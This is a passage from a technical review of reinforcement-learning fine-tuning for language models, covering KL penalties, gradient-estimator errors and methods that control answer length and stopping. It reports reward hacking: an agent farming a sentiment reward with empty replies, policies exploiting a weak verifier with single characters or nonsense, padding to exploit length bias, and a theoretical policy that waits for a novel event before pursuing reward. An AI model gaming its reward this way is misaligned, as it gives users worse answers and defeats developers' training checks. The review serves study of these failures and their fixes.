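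The agents learned to send empty replies. The student often responded to an empty reply with another, and the sentiment model gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. A warm reply could score more, but many empty ones fit into the same space. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent could make it almost certain that both sides would keep sending empty replies. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the agent only partly succeeded in keeping the replies empty.

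The agent had learned to end its turn before writing a word. Most of the KL came from the first few turns. After several empty turns in a row, the reference model also predicts an empty turn, so the agent can continue the pattern with almost no further KL penalty. The agent could learn this even if the sentiment model had no bias towards short replies, because it received a reward for every turn.

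Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named teacher won, with margins of error of about two to five points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against the reference model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the reference model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against the 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

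In a test with longer conversations but the same total KL budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. This happened even though the KL per token was lower, which one might expect to make the agent behave more like the reference model.

### Why the total matters more than the average

Suppose a policy always does something the reference model does with probability q, and otherwise imitates the reference model. Its whole-response KL is −ln(q), whatever the length of the answer. A policy with a KL of 10 nats can therefore always do something the reference model does once in 22,000 answers, and 20 nats is enough for something it does once in 485 million. Doing it only half the time adds less KL, so 10 nats is then enough for something the reference model does once in 1.9 billion answers.

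Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding to a shy student with silence. If so, the agent that stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral was more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to imitate.

The same arithmetic applies to answers that never end. Suppose the reference model enters a repetitive loop once in a million answers and continues it with probability 0.999 at each token. For a policy that always loops, entering the loop adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence, and each token after that adds 0.001 nats.

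| Length of the loop (tokens) | Whole-response KL (nats) | Per-token KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.0 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 14.8 | 0.015 |
| 8,000 | 21.8 | 0.003 |

A limit of 0.01 nats per token would rule out the shortest of these loops but permit the longest. Whole-response KL at least rises with length, which is why Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total. But a limit on the total still allows ordinary growth in length, since doubling the mean length can take as little as 0.31 nats. KL and length are also only weakly correlated in DPO, so the total doesn't show how a policy has changed.

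*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) seems to contradict this account. It proves that a policy whose reasoning has collapsed incurs a KL penalty that grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. But the proof assumes that the policy departs from the reference model at a constant fraction of positions. A policy that falls silent or enters a loop departs mostly at the beginning, then does roughly what the reference model would do in the same position.

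Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. A finite KL rules out anything that is impossible under the reference model. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two models give to any set of outcomes, and a limit of 0.1 on it would let 10% of a policy's outputs be ones the reference model never produces. However, standard language models give every token some probability, so very little is strictly impossible for them.

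### Why more training data might not help

Cohen and colleagues prove that an idealised imitator always assigns some probability to unfamiliar behaviour. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour seen so far and gives more weight to shorter ones.

Suppose one program imitates people for ever, and a second does the same until some simple event that has never happened in the data, then pursues the reward. Both predict the data equally well, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. The second program is longer, mostly because it has to describe the reward and the event, and each extra bit halves its weight. If it needs 20 more bits, it has about a millionth of the first program's weight, and a policy that waits for the event and then pursues the reward has a KL of at most about 14 nats.

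This bound doesn't depend on how long the policy acts. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows extremely slowly.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network resembles it only loosely. The experiment supports part of the argument, because a KL penalty towards a pretrained model didn't stop reinforcement learning from finding a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test the theorem's requirement that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are usually simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues say that both their reference model and their training were too weak for that. Their reference was also a raw pretrained model, and silence would probably have incurred a larger KL penalty against a supervised model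 that almost always replies.

### Rare errors with enormous scores

A low KL can also permit a very high reward if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues treat the learned reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL close to zero. If the error causes the heavy tail, the extra reward can come without any extra true value, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

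Suppose the reward's error is unrelated to true value and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise its average reward by at least 100 points if 1% of its answers have errors above 10,000, which takes a KL of only 0.22 nats. It can gain as much if one answer in 10,000 has an error above a million, which takes a KL of 0.003 nats. The answers are no better in either case. If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the first policy would need a KL of about 100 nats.

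The penalty works much better when errors in the learned reward are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's average true value then rises without limit as the penalty's weight, beta, falls, provided there is no upper limit on an answer's true value.

They tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable under the chat model that using it in 1% of answers would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average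 reward by only about 0.02.

This is reassuring about these two models, but the texts from the chat model were at most 133 tokens long. They provide little evidence about how a reward model scores answers of several thousand tokens, where a bias towards length would have its largest effect.

Like the random noise considered earlier, light-tailed errors that are independent of true value cannot explain the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think quality probably fell because errors are not independent of true value, and answers with large errors tend to be worse. Length bias can have this effect, because padding an answer raises its score and lowers its quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted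 much like stopping the run early.

### How training programs get the gradient wrong

In practice, a program estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens rather than computing it exactly, then adjusts the policy using the estimate's gradient, the direction that changes the estimate fastest. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a good estimate of KL can still give a wrong gradient.

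KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each sample and how often each sample occurs. Automatically differentiating a KL estimate in the loss captures only the first effect. If the estimate is the plain log-ratio, the gradient from that effect averages to exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise and does not hold the policy back.

In the earlier example of a single position, the reference model stops with probability 0.20 and the policy with 0.05. With a beta of 1, the correct gradient pushes the logit of the stopping token up by 0.074. The next table gives the average push from three common estimates of the KL, called k1, k2 and k3. Programs either differentiate the estimate as part of the loss or subtract it from the reward as a fixed number.

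| Estimate for each sampled token | Differentiated in the loss | Subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1: the log-ratio | 0 | +0.074 |
| k2: half the square of the log-ratio | +0.074 | −0.045 |
| k3: the log-ratio, plus reference probability divided by policy probability, minus 1 | +0.150 | −0.076 |

Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though its average is 0.062 nats and the true KL is 0.094. The estimates k1 and k3 average to the true KL, but differentiating either one gives the wrong gradient. According to Tang and Munos, published descriptions of GRPO and several open-source programs differentiate such estimates.

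GRPO differentiates k3, and the result at each position is the gradient of the KL with the two models swapped, KL(ref ‖ π). The swapped penalty has a different optimum. Tang and Munos give it as

β · ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model stops with probability 0.2, continuing scores one point more than stopping, and beta is 0.1. The optimal stopping probability is 0.00001 with the intended penalty and 0.018 with the swapped one. GRPO's error may therefore protect stopping better than the correct penalty would.

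The intended KL penalises dropped behaviour only lightly. A policy that never stops at this position has a KL of only 0.22 nats from the reference model, while the swapped KL is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in real training, where raising beta sharply reduced the intended KL but left the swapped KL much larger.

The swapped penalty does not prevent collapse either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that if one strategy scores at least D more than every other, the combined probability of the others is at most β/D times what it was under the reference model. With β = 0.001 and D = 1, the others keep at most a thousandth of their reference probability.

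k3 also becomes very noisy when a behaviour has almost disappeared. If the policy's stopping probability has fallen to 0.0001, the correct push is 0.0008 and the average push from k3 is 0.20. Nearly all of that average comes from the one sample in 10,000 in which the policy stops, where the push is about 2,000. A run could go a long time with hardly any pressure to stop and then receive a very large update, unless the program clips it.

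Subtracting k3 from the reward is worse because it pushes the policy in the wrong direction. In the example, k3 is far larger for a stop than for a continuation, so subtracting it penalises stopping and makes it even rarer.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, either subtracting k1 or k3 from the reward or differentiating it as a loss. Subtracting k3 led to complete or partial collapse at all four betas they tried. Differentiating k1 made many runs unstable, particularly with Llama. Subtracting k1, which gives the correct gradient, was stable, as was differentiating k3, but subtracting k1 produced more accurate models. At a beta of 0.05, its relative advantage with Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training problems, and with Llama it was 16% and 4%.

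A second error affects the gradient for whole answers. Many programs calculate it token by token and ignore how each token changes the KL of later tokens. As in distillation, this leaves out the part of the gradient that favours stopping to avoid later KL.

Tang and Munos found that these errors mattered most when the policy was far from the reference model, which is when developers most need the penalty to work. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a small KL, differentiating k3, the common implementation, gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as a correct token-level gradient. When they trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large KL, differentiating k3 did little to reduce the KL. The correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and whole-response gradients reduced it faster.

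These calculations assume that the samples come from the current policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to reweight each estimate when the samples come from another policy.

### Training without the penalty

Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models have left out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also uses a verifiable reward, so the policy has no learned reward to exploit.

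*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists several other projects that dropped the penalty and still got strong results. In tests by the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, the penalty was unnecessary and held back the growth in answer length. The Skywork-OR1 team found that with the penalty, the KL soon fell towards zero and accuracy on competition problems stopped improving. But two projects in the survey, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and also reported large gains, so dropping it is not essential.

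The case for dropping the KL penalty is much weaker when part of the reward is learned. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a policy trained with a small language model as the verifier. The policy learned to exploit the verifier by answering with either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text. Accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed.

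Even when a reward checks answers correctly, it doesn't protect abilities it never tests. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned faster without the KL penalty and did better on a reasoning test for most of the run, but its score later declined while the penalised model kept improving. The unpenalised model also did worse on general benchmarks throughout. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a beta of just 0.0001 prevented it.

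Large training runs often use answers from slightly older copies of the policy to avoid waiting for new answers. Shah and colleagues found that this could make training unstable without a KL penalty, and that a beta of 0.005 stabilised it as long as the program either subtracted k1 from the reward or differentiated k3.

A heavier KL penalty is not always safer. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a beta of 0.04 delayed collapse under GRPO but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares betas of 0.04 and 0.001. With 0.04, answers suddenly became long and often nonsensical for about 200 training steps before returning to normal, while their length stayed much more stable with 0.001. Occasional huge updates from the k3 estimator could cause such a surge, though this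 is a guess.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results, based on a simplified planning task. The penalty preserves useful variety when the reference model is already capable, but holds back learning when it is weak. The same probably applies to stopping, so it is worth staying close to a supervised model that ends its answers properly, especially when the reward is learned.

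A pretrained model may be a poor reference for stopping. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which concerns policies with continuous actions, reports that the penalty can become very large for actions to which the reference policy gives very low probability. The pretrained Qwen3 student described earlier gave the end-of-turn token a probability of about one in 100 billion. If that model were the reference, a policy that learned to end its answers with this token would incur a penalty of about 25 nats each time it stopped.

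## Rewards and penalties that control length and stopping

A KL penalty discourages every change in the policy, good or bad, and even a small KL budget allows much longer answers. Developers can control length more directly by correcting the reward model, adjusting the reward during training, or changing how training treats the stopping token. Correcting the reward model can remove an error in the reward. The other two approaches only counteract the error's effect on length, so the policy may still exploit it in some other way.

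### Separating length from quality in the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two final layers instead of one. Both layers read the same internal features, and the sum of their scores has to predict which answer people preferred. An extra loss,

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length),

pushes everything related to length into one of the two scores. A further loss keeps the layers' weight vectors perpendicular. Once the reward model is ready, developers discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone.

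Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When GPT-4 compared the resulting policies at average lengths of 210 tokens or more, those trained on the quality score beat those trained on an ordinary reward model at the same length, even though the ordinary runs had a larger tuning budget and could use a length penalty. Eight students who rated answers to 60 prompts also preferred the quality-score policies.

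But the correction is weaker than the near-zero correlation suggests. When people preferred the longer answer, the corrected model was right 82.4% of the time and the ordinary model 86.8%. When people preferred the shorter answer, the corrected model was right 45.4% of the time and the ordinary model 39.3%. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the ordinary model must have chosen the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the corrected model in about 73%. The loss measures correlation over a batch of different prompts, so a preference for length among answers to the same prompt can remain.

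A correlation of zero can also hide a curved relationship between length and reward. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point as an answer grows from 0 to 200 tokens, but only 0.2 points as it grows from 200 to 400. Subtracting 0.6 points for every 200 tokens removes the correlation, but the adjusted reward still rises by 0.4 points over the first 200 tokens and falls by 0.4 over the next 200.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve to a reward model's length bias. They first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. The reward model then trains further on the preferences, with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time, so that the fitted curve follows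 the bias as it changes. The bias was close to linear for short answers, flatter for medium ones and irregular for long ones.

They compared their method with ODIN on conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, using 7-billion-parameter models. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and excludes pairs of equal length. People chose the longer answer in 59% of the remaining pairs.

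| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Pairs in which the model chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% | 64% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 63% |
| Curved correction | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% | 55% |

ODIN hardly changed the model's choices here, while the curved correction made the model choose the longer answer slightly less often than people did. Whether this overcorrects depends on how much of people's preference for longer answers reflects quality. Zhao and colleagues report that the corrected model improved length-controlled win rates when they used it to choose the best of eight answers or to relabel preference pairs for DPO.

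These methods can help only where a reward model causes the growth in length, so they do nothing about GRPO's division by length or mismatched stopping tokens. In DPO, a corrected reward model can improve the labels, but the policy still extrapolates beyond the labelled pairs.

Both methods also need a feature that software can measure exactly, such as a token count. A flattering or overconfident tone is harder to isolate, and training may push a policy towards such a tone once it can no longer gain reward from length. *ODIN* leaves other kinds of exploitation to future work.

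### Additive and multiplicative penalties

A penalty on length can work whatever causes the growth. The simplest kind is additive, like the length term in length-regularised DPO:

reward − λ · length.

Li and colleagues object that a policy can earn this term by brevity alone, because each token it saves is worth the same in a good answer as in a bad one. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies instead. For each answer in a group of answers to the same prompt, the new reward is

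reward / (1 + α · length / mean length of the group),

where α sets the strength. A worthless answer with a reward of zero gains nothing by being short.

The table compares two answers to one prompt, one with 3,000 tokens and one with 1,000, so the mean length is 2,000. The additive penalty is 0.7 times the answer's length divided by the mean length, and α is 0.33. Each cell gives the long answer's reward, then the short one's.

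| | Original reward | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good long answer, poor short one | 0.80, 0.20 | −0.25, −0.15 | 0.54, 0.17 |
| Two worthless answers | 0, 0 | −1.05, −0.35 | 0, 0 |
| Two good answers of similar quality | 0.80, 0.78 | −0.25, 0.43 | 0.54, 0.67 |

In the first row, the additive penalty makes the poor answer win. A weight below 0.6 would avoid this. Under the multiplicative scheme, the good answer wins at any α, because its reward is four times as high and it is only three times as long. In the last row, the short answer, which is nearly as good as the long one, wins under both schemes.

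Lowering the penalty's weight does not solve the problem in the second row. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group of two answers that differ only in length, the shorter gets an advantage of +1 and the longer −1, however small the weight. On prompts that the policy always fails, training therefore favours shorter failed answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an additive penalty rapidly shortened answers and lowered the task reward at every weight they tried.

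Another way to avoid this is to penalise length only in correct answers. If every reward is 1 or 0, this method can be made identical to the multiplicative scheme. With graded rewards, developers have to choose a threshold for "correct", and every threshold Li and colleagues tried led to lower rewards than ordinary GRPO and shorter answers than the starting model's.

The effect of a length penalty also depends on the unit used to measure length. One earlier method penalises correct answers by how many standard deviations they exceed the group's mean length. On easy prompts, answers have nearly the same length, so a few extra tokens can count as a large excess. When Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, was 76.0% or 60.5% depending on the penalty's weight, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. On competition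 problems its accuracy did not fall, but it still used about 10,000 tokens. GR3 avoids exaggerating small differences in length by dividing by the mean length, which doesn't shrink towards zero when answers become alike.

Li and colleagues tested GR3 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on checked answers (the first three rows of the table) and on Qwen3 chat models trained with a reward model (the remaining rows). The table gives scores, with mean token counts in brackets.

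| Test | Starting model | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| MATH500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard, chat, 8B model | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled, 8B model | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
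| AlpacaEval, length-controlled, 4B model | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

In the last row, ordinary GRPO made answers almost three times as long and lowered the length-controlled win rate. The same model's score on Arena-Hard, which does not control for length, rose from 66.6 to 85.8, so the run would have looked like a success without the length-controlled test.

Li and colleagues set α to the largest value at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage at the start of training. They also discard groups in which every answer gets the top reward, because any penalty would give the longer answers in those groups a negative advantage.

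This procedure gave an α of 0.33 for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat, where doubling an answer's length from the group's average lowers its reward by about 0.1%. This small penalty still prevented answers from doubling in length, possibly because the chat reward is a sigmoid of the difference between the answer's score and a reference answer's score, so it flattens out near 1. For two answers that beat the reference by 7 and 8 points, the rewards differ by only 0.0006. If one answer is 1.5 times the group's mean length and the other is half the mean, the penalty alone makes a difference of 0.0013. Length would then decide more comparisons as the policy improved, which would fit the chat run, where lengths first rose and then fell.

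The sigmoid is also needed because GR3 fails with negative rewards. Dividing −1 by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so the longer of two equally bad answers would get the higher reward.

GR3 adds a penalty that offsets the reward model's bias towards length, but it doesn't correct the reward model itself, so any other bias in the reward still affects training. The length-controlled scores are good evidence that the chat models improved, but a language model assigned them, and it may share some of the reward model's other preferences.

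### Budgets and hard limits

A fixed penalty has to suit the whole of training, although the policy's answers change as it learns. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the penalty's weight follow the policy instead. Developers choose a budget B for the average length. An answer of length L costs

max((L − B)/B, 0),

and training subtracts λ times this cost from the reward. After each batch, λ rises if the mean length was above the budget and falls if it was below. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted beta in a similar way to hit a target KL. If the policy stays within its budget, λ drops to zero and training becomes ordinary GRPO.

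The penalty is zero for every answer within the budget B, so if B is 2,000 tokens, an answer of 500 tokens has no advantage over one of 1,500. Shortening a wrong answer can still raise its reward, but only until the answer reaches the budget. When Liu and colleagues used a plain linear penalty instead, it drove the policy towards extremely short answers.

They also cap λ at B/(longest allowed length − B). With a budget B of 2,000 tokens and a limit of 4,000, the cap is 1. A correct answer that uses all 4,000 tokens then loses at most 1 point, so its reward is at least zero and a short wrong answer can never score higher.

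Liu and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the method with rewards of 1 or 0. They prove that clipping the cost reduces the reward by at most B divided by the longest allowed length, compared with the best policy within the budget. In this example, that bound is half of the maximum reward, so the guarantee is weak. They describe the bound as conservative.

With this budget, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 2,462 tokens on four mathematics tests, down from 5,176, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Ordinary GRPO also shortened the answers, to 3,484 tokens with 48.4% accuracy, so the budget accounts for only part of the reduction. The budget applies to the average length over training prompts, and on the hardest of the four tests, answers averaged 3,976 tokens.

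*DLER* uses a cruder rule that gives zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. It argues that such limits hurt accuracy mainly because GRPO handles the resulting rewards badly. The policy learns nothing from a prompt when all 16 answers score zero or when all 16 are correct. Nearly half of the prompts had all-zero scores at the start of training, and close to 40% had all-correct answers later.

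The remedy has three parts. First, training discards any group of answers that all received the same reward, and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Second, it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own, which reduces the influence of groups in which nearly all answers received the same reward. When GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation, as it usually does, a single success among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.9. Third, training allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, because PPO-style clipping had been blocking updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

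With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers on five mathematics tests shrank from an average of 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose on all five. Discarding uniform groups also made answers lengthen again after an initial drop, so the policy used more of the 4,000 tokens available. When the researchers combined the same changes with several more elaborate length penalties, the penalties all gave roughly the same trade-off between accuracy and length. They conclude that the optimiser matters more than the penalty.

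The accuracy gains are less certain than the shortening. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, *DLER* reports 55.6% for its 7-billion-parameter model and 55.4% for the starting model. Li and colleagues tested the published model on the same problems and got 49.5%, against 52.4% for the starting model. Both found that the trained model's answers were about 3,200 tokens long. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences in testing could account for much of the disagreement. The same training lowered a stronger 8-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 66.4% to 63.5%. *DLER* attributes this drop to public training data that was too limited for such a capable model.

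When the reward comes from checking answers, it usually has no error to correct, and these methods simply penalise extra tokens. A budget could also limit length under a learned reward, but training would still optimise the policy for that reward within the budget, and the policy might produce more of whatever else the reward model overvalues.

### Length as a secondary preference

On open-ended prompts, rewards vary by degree and answers to the same prompt often score almost the same, so a length penalty can easily change which answers training favours. To measure how often this happens, Weng and colleagues applied GR3, with an α of 0.3, to stored groups of answers. GR3 reversed the sign of the advantage for 5% of answers scored by a reward model and 19% of those scored by a language model with a rubric. When they converted the same scores to 1 or 0, it reversed the sign for under 1% of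 answers.

A length penalty is meant to cause some of these reversals, as in the last row of the earlier table, where a slightly worse answer wins because it is much shorter. But the penalty can also affect an answer indirectly. If several short answers in a group get a bonus, the group's average rises, and an answer without a bonus can fall below it.

Weng and colleagues' method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), calculates each advantage from quality alone and only then adds a bonus for brevity:

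new advantage = quality advantage + λ · h.

The value h lies between 0 and 1. It is positive only for answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average length of such answers. The weight λ is larger when the answers with a positive advantage have similar rewards, and smaller when their rewards differ clearly. The adjustment does not change the sign of any advantage.

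This bonus cut the length of Qwen3-4B's answers by about a third without lowering its average score. GR3 shortened them by about as much but lowered the score from 32.0 to 29.2. The larger GLM model scored 60.3 without length control, 60.0 with QGLAS and 55.1 with GR3. To test how much sign reversals matter, Weng and colleagues reran GR3 with every reversed advantage set to zero. The policy then kept 87% of the original gain in quality instead of 76%, with answers of about the same length, so reversals explain only part of the loss. With a fixed λ, QGLAS kept only 82% of the gain, although it still reversed no signs.

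To match the shortening from QGLAS, Weng and colleagues ran GR3 with an unusually high α, more than 200 times the value that Li and colleagues' calibration selected for chat. Their results show that QGLAS is better when developers want answers much shorter than the reward alone would produce, but are weaker evidence about a penalty meant only to stop growth. The results also limit *DLER*'s conclusion about optimisers to checked answers, because the form of length control made a large difference here even with the same optimiser.

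Preserving signs can favour a long answer over a much shorter one that is almost as good. If a group consisted only of the two good answers in the earlier table, with rewards of 0.80 and 0.78, QGLAS would reinforce the 3,000-token answer and discourage the one a third as long, because the short answer is below the group's average in quality. Weng and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, so QGLAS would usually have several above-average answers to choose from.

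It also means that errors in the reward carry over to QGLAS. If the reward model scores a padded answer above a better short one, the padded answer keeps its positive advantage. Length control also did not reverse the decline on IFBench, the instruction-following test mentioned earlier, where Qwen3-4B scored about a point lower still with QGLAS.

### Answers that never stop

A length penalty treats an answer that ends after 4,000 tokens much like one that software cuts off there. Developers can also score an answer on whether it has a stopping token. The simplest version is the fixed reward of −1 that Huang and colleagues give to an answer without one.

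How strongly this penalty discourages unfinished answers depends on the scores that finished answers receive. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a finished summary scores 0.65, so leaving out the stopping token would have lost 1.65 points. But a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If typical answers to a difficult prompt score −3, a policy gains 2 points by never stopping and receiving −1 instead. The penalty is therefore safe only if it is lower than nearly all the scores of finished answers.

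Penalising answers that reach the token limit also works better for preventing a collapse in the stopping probability than for reversing one. Suppose the probability has fallen to one in a million per token, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Then 0.8% of answers end by themselves, and a group of 16 has only a 12% chance of containing at least one. In the other groups every answer gets −1, so every advantage under GRPO is zero and the policy gets no training signal about stopping.

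Scoring truncated answers as failures can also be unfair, because an answer may have been heading towards a correct result. Some developers therefore mask truncated answers, or leave them out of the update. Verma describes a run in which this widely recommended setting stalled learning. Many of the model's answers were long for good reason and regularly reached the limit, so masking discarded most of each batch. The remaining answers rarely differed in reward, the reward stopped rising, and the cause did not appear in the logs. Verma recommends raising the limit and always recording what share of the batch such settings remove. Verma gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how the problem can arise.

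GRPO can learn from a group of answers only if the group contains both a correct and a wrong answer. Suppose training samples eight answers per prompt and half of the finished answers are correct. If every answer finishes, 99% of groups contain both. If 75% of answers reach the length limit and training masks them, only 41% of groups do.

Masking truncated answers also removes all direct pressure against endless ones. An answer that loops until it reaches the length limit is not penalised, and if the logs average the reward over unmasked answers only, that average can look normal while the truncation rate climbs. Masking suits training in which truncation is rare and mostly accidental. If answers run on because the policy has stopped ending them, a penalty at least pushes the policy towards stopping, provided that some answers in the group still finish.

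### When averaging over tokens rewards stopping early

SimPO, a well-known variant of DPO with no reference model, uses a length-normalised loss of the kind mentioned earlier, which offsets the advantage of long answers:

−log σ(β · average log-probability of the preferred answer − β · average log-probability of the rejected answer − margin).

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues argue in *REFA* (2024) that this creates the opposite problem. Language models tend to become more certain as a text goes on because they have more context to predict from. Long answers therefore have higher average log-probabilities than short ones. The loss falls when the rejected answer's average falls, and one way to lower that average is to make the answer shorter.

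Suppose a rejected answer of 200 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.8, and its first 50 tokens average −1.2. The preferred answer averages −0.9, beta is 2 and the margin is zero. With the full rejected answer, the value inside σ is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80. With only the first 50 tokens, the value is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. Cutting the rejected answer to 50 tokens almost halves the loss without teaching the model anything about why the answer was bad.

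Training can't shorten the rejected answers in a fixed dataset, but it can raise the model's probability of stopping partway through them, which makes the tokens that follow less likely and lowers the average token probability. If developers collect new answers between rounds, the next rejected answers may be shorter. Gupta and colleagues state the link between length and certainty as a conjecture and support it with a plot for two models on one dataset. The plot shows that the incentive could exist, but showing that it affects training would require measuring the stopping probability inside rejected answers before and after training.

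Their remedy is a penalty on the stopping token. For each answer y in the data, preferred or rejected, they add

λ · (probability of stopping at the end of y) · max(0, target length − length of y)

to the loss. The target is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt. An answer 400 tokens shorter than the longest one adds up to 0.02 to the loss with the λ of 0.00005 that worked best for one model.

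This penalty lowers the stopping probability at the natural end of every answer except the longest, including short answers that people preferred. Average length rose steadily with λ, and answers got worse when λ was too large. If used carelessly, the penalty could cause the collapse in stopping that other methods try to prevent. If a model has several stopping tokens, the penalty would also have to apply to their summed probability, because otherwise the model could switch from one to another.

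The same idea can shorten answers. Gupta and colleagues also tried a term that raises the probability of stopping where an answer in the data ends, and another that discourages stopping before a chosen budget and encourages it afterwards. Increasing the weight on the second term moved the average length towards the budget. For both terms, the length-controlled win rate was highest at a moderate weight.

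REFA raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 25.6%, compared with 22.0% for SimPO. The stopping penalty may account for only part of this gain, because REFA also compares whole sets of good and bad answers instead of single pairs.

Later results suggest that answers grew longer again. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, using a reward model to sort fresh answers into good and bad before each round. The ordinary win rate rose from 38.7% after the first round to 60.3% after the third, while the length-controlled rate rose from 37.4% to 52.2%. The gap between them grew from 1 point to 8, as one would expect if answers were getting longer. A penalty on stopping too early does not remove a reward model's preference for length, and here it also encourages longer answers.

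## Other ways to keep the model near its starting point

Length controls don't stop the rest of the policy from drifting, and an ordinary KL penalty can miss large changes in behaviour. Several other methods limit how far the whole policy moves from the reference model. Most of them treat all tokens alike, but a 200-token answer contains only one stopping token. Such a method can keep the average token close to the reference model while the probability of stopping collapses. Few experiments have measured stopping under these methods, so most of what follows about stopping is inferred from how each method works.

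### Mixing in pretraining text or good answers

In 2022, the InstructGPT team added the term for pretraining text mentioned earlier, so that training maximised

penalised reward + γ · average log-probability of the pretraining text,

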